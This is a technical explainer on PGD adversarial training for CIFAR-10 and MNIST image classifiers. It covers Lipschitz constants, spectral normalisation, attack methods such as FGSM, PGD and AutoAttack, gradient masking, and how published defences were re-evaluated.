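# PGD adversarial training as a robustness baseline: its effect on estimated Lipschitz constants and how it compares with spectral normalisation

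## What do robustness, Lipschitz constants and spectral norms mean?

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an attack alters each batch of images to raise the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered images instead of the originals. Researchers usually compare other defences with this method. Networks trained this way also respond less abruptly to small changes in their input, and the usual measure of that abruptness is the Lipschitz constant. Spectral normalisation controls this constant directly by limiting the weights of each layer. Comparing the two methods requires a few definitions and an inequality that relates the Lipschitz constant to robustness.

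### Adversarial examples and budgets

An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, including ships, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network turns that list into ten raw scores called logits, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function can turn the logits into probabilities, but it keeps their order, so it does not change the prediction.

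Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes too small to notice could make a network misclassify images it had classified correctly. They called the altered images adversarial examples. They altered a random selection of pictures so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified them all as ostriches. Random noise does far less harm. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

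Any image can be turned into any other if the changes are large enough, so a claim of robustness has to limit how much an attacker can change the image. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and it is only meaningful with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. *VanillaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, uses both.

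The denominator 255 comes from image files, which often store each colour value in 8 bits and so have 256 levels, 1/255 apart. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than one step, since the file format discards them. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight steps, about 3% of the full range.

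Neither budget permits all the attacks that the other does. An attacker who uses the whole ℓ∞ budget on every value makes a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can use all of it on one colour value of one pixel, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget, or spread it evenly, which moves each value by only about 2.3 steps. A result at one budget does not carry over to the other.

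### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated budget. AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, is a common choice. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable test. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* have clean accuracies of 82–94% and robust accuracies of 27–64% at a budget of 8/255.

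Robust accuracy errs on the optimistic side. When an attack fails on an image, a better attack may still succeed, and the field has a long record of defences that looked strong until someone tuned the attack properly. Certified accuracy errs the other way. It is the share of test images for which there is a proof that the model classifies them correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The true worst-case accuracy lies somewhere between the two. Computing it exactly is impractical for networks of any interesting size, because complete verification of ordinary networks is an NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method. (The vocabulary varies: Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, reserve "robust accuracy" for the true worst-case figure. Most experimental papers mean accuracy under an attack.)

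A low certified accuracy therefore does not show that a model is easy to fool. Brau and colleagues stress that a network may be hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it, while a simple linear classifier has exact proofs that may cover only tiny perturbations. Certificates can also be wrong in practice, because the theorem applies to real numbers and the program that implements it uses rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe a case in which a certifier reported 98.42% of a handwritten-digit test set as robust at a budget of 1.58, but researchers found adversarial examples within that distance.

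### Lipschitz constants, Jacobians and spectral norms

Robustness at a given budget is a yes-or-no property of each image. The Lipschitz constant describes the function as a whole: it is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If f is the map from pixels to logits, then L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If a function has Lipschitz constant L = 5, moving its input by a distance of 0.1 moves its output by at most 0.5. The input and output distances can be measured in different norms, but both norms have to be stated.

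This is the global constant. The local Lipschitz constant is the same ratio taken only over inputs within a given distance of one point, for example within ε of a test image. It never exceeds the global constant and may be much smaller. The global constant has to hold even for inputs far apart, and most points in pixel space look like random noise. For that reason, according to *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), it can be loose and fail to reflect how the network behaves near a particular input.

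The local Lipschitz constant can also be expressed using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input at one point. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this matrix has ten rows and 3,072 columns. Multiplying it by a very small change in the image closely approximates the resulting change in the logits. The local Lipschitz constant over a ball is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector, at any point in the ball. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a kink where the derivative does not exist. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that the equality still holds with a generalised Jacobian, which at a kink includes the derivatives on every side of it and their weighted averages. The Jacobian at the test image describes only one point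 in the ball, so the logits may change slowly there but much faster nearby.

When both norms are ℓ2, a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it equals the matrix's largest singular value. The matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, and the spectral norm is the length of the longest half-axis. A linear layer computes Wx + b. Its Jacobian is W at every point, whatever b is, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. Convolutions, the main building block of image networks, are also linear and have their own spectral norms.

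For a plain network of linear layers and ReLUs, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but not necessarily its exact value. If one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the pair stretches them by at most 6. A ReLU between them doesn't raise this bound, because it never increases a distance. Szegedy and colleagues computed a bound for each of AlexNet's eight layers with weights. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000.

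The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower than the product of the layers' spectral norms, because successive layers need not stretch in the same direction. For example, one linear layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might do the reverse. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged and have Lipschitz constant 1. Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not prove that adversarial examples exist, though small enough bounds rule them out.

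For example, a linear classifier with two inputs might compute the score w·x = 3x₁ + 4x₂, where w = (3, 4), and choose class A when the score is positive and class B when it is negative. The Jacobian is the row (3, 4) everywhere, so the local and global Lipschitz constants are equal. In ℓ2, the score rises fastest in the direction of w, where each unit of distance adds √(3² + 4²) = 5. In ℓ∞, the attacker can move both coordinates by the full amount at once, so each unit adds 3 + 4 = 7. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 5 in ℓ2 and 7 in ℓ∞.

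The difference is modest in two dimensions, but with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, the ℓ∞ constant is about 55 times the ℓ2 constant. Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to explain adversarial examples. Even in a linear model, many imperceptible changes add up to a large change in the score when each pushes it in the wrong direction. Their linear classifier for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25.

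### From a margin to a safe radius

In the linear example, the point x = (0.2, 0.1) has score 1, and an attacker must lower the score to zero to change the prediction. In ℓ2 the score falls by at most 5 per unit of distance, so no perturbation shorter than 1/5 = 0.2 is enough. In ℓ∞ it falls by at most 7 per unit, so the limit is 1/7, or about 0.143. Both limits are exact here. For ℓ2, subtracting (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2, gives (0.08, −0.06), where the score is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0.

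The same argument works for any two-class score f, even a curved one. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the certified radius as |f(x)|/K, where K is any upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of f. For a curved score, this radius is still guaranteed, but it usually underestimates the distance to the boundary because the score need not change at its steepest rate all the way there.

With more than two classes, the margin replaces the score. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, and the prediction is correct as long as the margin is positive. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than margin/(√2·L) can change a correct prediction. The √2 appears because L here is the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector. If that vector moves a distance d, the correct logit can fall by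 d/√2 while another rises by d/√2, which shrinks the margin by √2·d. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the general version, in which the factor is 2 when both norms are ℓ∞. No extra factor is necessary when L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself, as in the two-class case.

Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying every logit by ten makes both ten times larger and leaves the radius unchanged. A low Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself, since a function that gives the same output for every image has a constant of zero and is useless. A large margin is no evidence of robustness either. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. For an ordinary ResNet-56, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, an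 average slope of nearly 150. The other network is 1-Lipschitz, which means its output never changes by more than its input does, measured in ℓ2 distance. Its margin is only 0.34, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

How close the guaranteed radius comes to the true one depends on which Lipschitz constant is used. A local constant gives a larger radius than the global one, provided the region it covers is at least as large as that radius, and a computed upper bound gives a smaller radius than either. On a conventionally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that replacing their computed bound with the true global constant would make the radius 39.9 times larger. Using the local constant instead would enlarge it by a further factor of 1.13, and the smallest adversarial perturbation they found was 1.82 times larger still. These numbers are rough because both true constants were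 estimated from the steepest gradients found in a search. But the guaranteed radius was roughly eighty times smaller than the smallest perturbation found, and most of that gap clearly came from the computed bound.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues proposed early forms of two ways to try to make a network smoother. The first was to mix adversarial examples into the training data, as PGD adversarial training does. This puts no limit on the Lipschitz constant, and any smoothness it produces comes from fitting attacked inputs near the training images. The second was to penalise the Lipschitz bound of each layer. Spectral normalisation also acts on the weights, and its limit on each layer holds for every possible input, including those far from the training images.

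## How does PGD adversarial training work?

PGD adversarial training needs an attack fast enough to run anew on every batch. Szegedy and colleagues had to solve a slow optimisation problem for each adversarial example, and Goodfellow and colleagues noted that this made training on such examples impractical at the time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They first defined the objective a robust classifier should minimise, then looked for an attack and a training procedure that would come close to minimising it.

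### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to lower the average loss on the training images. The loss for an image x with correct label y is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.10 gives about 2.3.

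Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner part, the maximisation over δ, is an attack on a network whose weights stay fixed. The outer part, the minimisation over θ, is training. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a clean photograph of a ship, but only 0.10 on the worst allowed version of it. Ordinary training has almost nothing left to correct here, since the loss is 0.05. The min-max objective counts the same image at 2.3. (Objectives of this kind are much older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939.)

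The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, because the maximum is inside the minimum. When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An image whose inner maximum is below ln 2 therefore has no adversarial examples within the budget. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum, which an attack may not reach.

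### From one gradient step to several

Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a quick approximate solution to the inner problem, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient g of the loss with respect to the image, which a single backward pass through the network gives for all 3,072 colour values at once. If the loss were linear in the image, a perturbation δ would raise it by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, and the attacker would do best to move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

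δ = ε · sign(g)

For a linear classifier, this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. With the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ from the previous section, it lowers a class A point's score by 7ε, the most the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant allows.

Even this crude attack gives much better training images than random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a normally trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples with ε = 0.25. Training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86–90%, whereas training on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. Random changes to some pixels raise the loss and changes to others lower it, so the effects mostly cancel across the image.

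The weakness of FGSM is that a deep network's loss is not linear. The gradient at the clean image may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of 8/255. For this reason Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, strongly advise against FGSM for both attack and defence. PGD takes several smaller steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one. With an ℓ∞ budget, one update of the network goes as follows:

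1. Draw a batch of images with their labels. For each image, choose a random starting perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the altered image x + δ, without changing the weights.
3. Add the step size α to every entry of δ whose gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
4. Project δ back into the allowed set by cutting any entry above ε down to ε and raising any entry below −ε to −ε.
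5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked batch with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower that loss.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to a single formula:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

The next batch starts again from clean images, because the weights have changed and earlier adversarial examples would be out of date. Each update needs K gradient computations for the attack and one more for the weights, which makes training several times slower.

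For example, suppose ε = 8/255, the step size is 2/255, and the random start puts one colour value 5/255 above its original level. If the gradient for that value is positive, the first step increases the offset to 7/255. A second positive gradient increases it to 9/255, which exceeds ε, so the projection reduces it to 8/255. The offset stays there while the gradient remains positive. If the gradient turns negative, the next step reduces the offset to 6/255.

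The result must also be a valid image, so implementations normally clip the altered pixels to the range from 0 to 1. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) makes this point about FGSM. With clipping, a pixel that starts at 252/255 can increase by at most 3/255, even if the budget is larger.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly confusing, since the attack increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as gradient descent on the negative loss, while Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, calls the usual name incorrect and prefers "ascent". The attack is also useful without adversarial training. For example, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used it to test models that answer questions about images.

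With an ℓ2 budget, the loop is the same but the step and the projection change. The attacker now has a limited total length to spend, and it pays to spend more of it on the pixels with larger gradients. The step therefore follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α:

δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖₂

If the new δ is longer than ε, the ℓ2 projection multiplies the whole vector by ε/‖δ‖₂. With ε = 0.5 and a δ of length 0.6, every entry shrinks to five sixths of its size. The ℓ∞ projection changes only the entries whose absolute value exceeds ε. FGSM also has an ℓ2 version, which *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

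FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε, starting from the clean image. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 by following the loss along the line from each clean image to its attacked version. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster near the clean image, but PGD always reached a higher loss at the edge of the box. FGSM also moves nearly every pixel by exactly ε and gives only one perturbation per image. A network can therefore learn to resist that narrow set of examples and remain defenceless against PGD.

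The random start gives an image a new starting point each time it comes up in training. It also guards against a failure the tutorial describes, in which the network learns a loss that is nearly flat at the training images but steep just beside them. An attack that always started at the clean image would then get a misleading first gradient. This failure does not always occur. The tutorial's MNIST network was trained without random starts, at a budget of 0.1, and its error rate under PGD was about 2.8% whether or not the test attack used a random start.

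### The restart experiment

The inner problem has many local maxima, and a single run of PGD reaches only one of them. If the loss varied widely between maxima, a single run would often miss the worst perturbations, and the network would train on attacks that were too easy. Mądry and colleagues measured this variation on five images each from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, for both an ordinarily trained network and an adversarially trained one. For each image, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ box around it, continued each run until the loss levelled off, and recorded the final loss.

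The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained network. The runs ended at different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the box. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that works out at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4. The angles between the maxima were close to 90 degrees. Halfway along the straight line between two maxima, the loss was clearly lower than at either end, though still well above the loss at a random point.

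This is good evidence that one random start per image is enough during training, because further starts would mostly find other maxima with similar loss. Madry and colleagues also conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients will find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks.

The experiment can't prove that PGD finds the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist. The box around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and 100,000 starts could easily miss a narrow peak. All the runs also used the same kind of attack. If a network's gradients pointed PGD away from the damaging perturbations, the runs could still reach similar losses, all of them too low. This is called gradient masking, and detecting it takes a different kind of attack, such as one that doesn't use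 the network's gradients.

Restarts are still useful when testing a finished network, even if different starts reach similar losses. Mądry and colleagues attacked their MNIST network with 40 steps of PGD and measured an accuracy of 93.2% with one start per image and 90.4% with twenty. Presumably some images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small difference in loss changes the prediction.

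A high cross-entropy also doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Cevher illustrates this with a picture of a dog and four possible classes. One perturbation lowers the probability of the dog class to 0.49 and raises another class to 0.51, so the network misclassifies the picture, with a loss of about 0.71. A second perturbation spreads the probabilities almost evenly, with 0.26 for the dog and less for each of the other classes. The network is still right, but the loss is about 1.35. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the second perturbation, even though only the first causes a misclassification.

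Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the min-max formulation is part of the reason the trained networks have limited robustness. Cevher presents an alternative in which the attacker maximises the amount by which a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's, while the network still trains on cross-entropy.

### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

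After the attack, training updates the weights on the attacked images just as it would on ordinary data. It isn't obvious that this lowers the min-max objective, because the worst perturbation changes with the weights, but the update is computed as if it were fixed.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, justifies the shortcut under certain conditions. Let φ(θ) be the inner maximum for one image. The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of perturbations and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights varies continuously. If there is also only one worst perturbation, δ*, then

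∇φ(θ) = ∇θ loss(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation, with that perturbation held fixed. A small change in the weights also shifts the worst perturbation, but this shift barely changes the loss because the loss is nearly flat around its maximum.

A one-dimensional example from Cevher shows how this works and how it can fail. Let the loss be θδ, where the attacker may choose any δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 2, the worst choice is δ = 1. With δ held at 1, the loss has slope 1 in θ. The slope of |θ| at θ = 2 is also 1, so the shortcut gives the right answer.

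At θ = 0, however, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. If the attack returns δ = 1, the slope is again 1 and gradient descent lowers θ, say to −0.1, which raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1. When there are several maximisers, the worst-case loss changes in any direction at the highest of their individual rates. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that reducing the loss at one adversarial example may therefore leave the network more exposed to another near the same image.

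Mądry and colleagues overlooked this case. A corollary in their paper stated that a step against the gradient at any single maximiser lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient isn't zero. Their proof showed that the loss rises along the gradient, and they inferred that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference fails for |θ| at θ = 0, where the function rises in both directions. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample to the corollary in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* and showed that the problem doesn't depend on the learning rate.

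Exact ties are probably rare in a real network, but the restart experiment suggests that near-ties are common, since it found many maxima that were far apart but had almost equal loss. With a near-tie, a short enough step still lowers the worst-case loss, but a longer step may raise the loss at another maximum enough to make it the new worst case.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses many adversarial examples per image to find a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Early in training on CIFAR-10, networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales activations using batch averages) gained robustness faster with this method than with PGD training. PGD training still did better in networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues said current theory could not explain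 why. Cevher, a co-author of that work, concludes that the flaw does not seem to matter in practice.

Another problem is that PGD stops short of the exact maximum. In the example with θ = 2, an attack that stopped at δ = 0 would give a slope of zero, and θ would not move. An attack that stopped at δ = −0.5 would give a negative slope, so gradient descent would increase θ and the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that in adversarial training generally, a poor solution to the inner maximisation may produce a useless update or none.

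Mądry and colleagues answered this objection by applying the theorem to a smaller region around the perturbation that PGD found, in which it really is the maximum. The argument supports a modest claim. A small weight update lowers the loss at that particular adversarial example, but it may do nothing for the rest of the box. (ReLUs also break the theorem's smoothness condition, but only at isolated kinks, which they expected training never to hit exactly.)

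Their main evidence was that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training on both datasets. This is encouraging, but the loss was measured with the same attack the network was trained against. The tutorial also reports from experience that the better the attack solves the inner problem, the better the training works.

Proofs about the whole procedure cover only much simpler cases. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora) proves that the inner PGD attack converges for two-layer networks when the attacker uses a modified loss. Its guarantee for training as a whole also assumes that a linear boundary can separate the classes. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, if the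 attacker and the classifier take turns playing their best responses. This result does not apply directly to PGD training, which changes the weights only slightly after each attack, but it does show that a perfect attack would not be enough to guarantee convergence.

### Usual settings and the TRADES variant

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with K = 7 steps of 2/255 and a budget of ε = 8/255. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) used K = 10 steps of 0.007 and ε = 0.031, which is almost the same budget with slightly smaller steps. Seven steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 14/255, so a pixel that starts at one end of the allowed interval, which is 16/255 wide, can't reach the other end. Ten steps of 0.007 are enough to cross it. Tests normally use more steps than training, and both groups used 20 for their standard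 CIFAR-10 tests.

Both groups also trained on MNIST, with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of ε = 0.3. This large budget is reasonable because the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them after changes of that size. The natural ceiling is 0.5, where an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey.

TRADES, a variant by Zhang and colleagues that changes the loss as well as the settings, is now a common alternative to the original method. Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only attacked images and compares the network's predictions with the correct labels. The TRADES loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image, which rewards clean accuracy. The second measures how far the prediction on an attacked image differs from the prediction on the clean one, regardless of the correct label. The attack maximises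 this difference. It starts from the clean image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at the clean image itself the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero. A weight, written 1/λ, multiplies the second term and sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues used weights of 1 and 6 in their main experiments, and the higher weight gave higher robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

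## Why is PGD adversarial training the standard baseline?

PGD adversarial training became the standard baseline because it met the conditions for one early, when most rival methods failed as soon as someone attacked them properly. These conditions are stricter for robustness than for most baselines. The method must come with a threat model, which states which perturbations the network should withstand and what the attacker knows. Its score must hold up against new attacks designed specifically for it, and other researchers must be able to obtain the same model and repeat the measurement.

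Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, against a white-box attacker, who has full access to the network. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because taking ten seconds to attack instead of one does not make a network more robust. Mądry and colleagues stated how large the attacker's changes could be, assumed a white-box attacker, published their code and invited the public to attack their networks.

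### The original results

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network had 98.8% clean accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 95.6% under FGSM, a one-step attack, and to 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. A network of the same design with ordinary training had 99.2% clean accuracy but only 6.4% under FGSM.

CIFAR-10 was much harder. At 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Black-box attacks did less damage. The network kept at least 64.2% accuracy on adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy, and about 86% on those made on an ordinarily trained copy.

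The method also needed large networks. On MNIST, the smallest networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although ordinary training worked well on them. A robust classifier has to keep a whole box around each image on the correct side of the decision boundary, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a standard network ten times wider. Network size therefore affects every later comparison with their result.

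### How rival defences failed

In early 2018 several other defences seemed to do as well or better. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The other two, which didn't rely on it, were PGD adversarial training and a close relative.

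One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for ordinary PGD's steps. Athalye and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which keeps the encoding when computing the network's output but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. At a budget of 0.031, BPDA reduced the encoded network's accuracy from 50% to zero.

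Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training was originally measured at 80% robust accuracy. The new attack reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attributed this result to training with an attack too weak to prepare the network for a stronger one.

Other defences hid their gradients with randomness. One resized and padded each ImageNet photograph at random before classifying it, so the gradient for one random draw was of little use against the next. An attack that averaged the gradient over many draws reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. PixelDefend used a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%, and adding it to an adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

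Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, and Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate any of the claims made for it. The claims for a related method, cascade adversarial training, also held, but they were modest, at about 15% accuracy with a budget of 0.015, where PGD adversarial training has more than 70%.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of masked gradients: a one-step attack does better than a many-step one, a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful, and an unlimited budget still leaves some images correctly classified. They reported that Mądry and colleagues' own evaluation had covered all five.

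A clean result on this checklist is only weak evidence of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although the signs don't cover every known case of gradient obfuscation. The better evidence for PGD adversarial training is that years of attacks lowered its score by only a few points.

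### AutoAttack

After 2018, researchers still chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences, so published robust accuracies were often not comparable. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

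Two of the attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set intervals, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help. It never uses a gradient, so gradient masking cannot weaken it in the usual way.

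The two APGD versions maximise different losses. One uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish regardless of step size. The gradient is a sum of terms weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes, and large logits can make those probabilities vanish. Suppose the three highest logits are 10, 8 and 2, and the first belongs to the correct class. The second class then has a probability of about 12%. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes no prediction, but it reduces that probability to around 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and leaves the attack with no gradient to follow.

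The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, this gives −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25, whether or not the logits are multiplied by 100. The loss becomes positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image. (AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which tries nine wrong classes in turn.)

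The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across the ℓ∞ models that Croce and Hein compared, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD attack on cross-entropy, 54.00% under APGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD with the DLR loss. The difference was much larger for one CIFAR-10 model, whose robust accuracy was 89.48% under APGD on cross-entropy but zero under the targeted DLR version.

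Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 and by more than 30 points for eight. The CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and their MNIST model from 89.62% to 88.50%. (The higher scores differ slightly from those in the original paper, apparently because they belong to the networks released for the public challenge.) TRADES, the variant with a separate term for clean images, fell from 56.43% to 53.08%.

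Several defences that had reported better results than Mądry and colleagues turned out to be worse, including some forms of adversarial training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, from 2019, fell from 58.6% to 29.35%. But the most robust models in the comparison were all trained with variations on PGD adversarial training or fine-tuned with it.

Cross-entropy attacks still overestimate the robustness of newer models, though by much less than in the worst cases of 2020. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tested several of these models with APGD on cross-entropy and then added the targeted DLR attack. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the measured accuracy fell from 70.28% to 67.31% and from 73.48% to 70.73%. The drop was about 5 points on CIFAR-100 and less than 1 point for CIFAR-10 networks tested in ℓ2. A gain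 of two or three points over a baseline is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness if the two scores come from different attacks.

### RobustBench and the current records

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and offers many of them for download. According to its documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, it restricts entries to models without randomness or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model, and uses the lower accuracy in the ranking when such an attack is more successful than AutoAttack.

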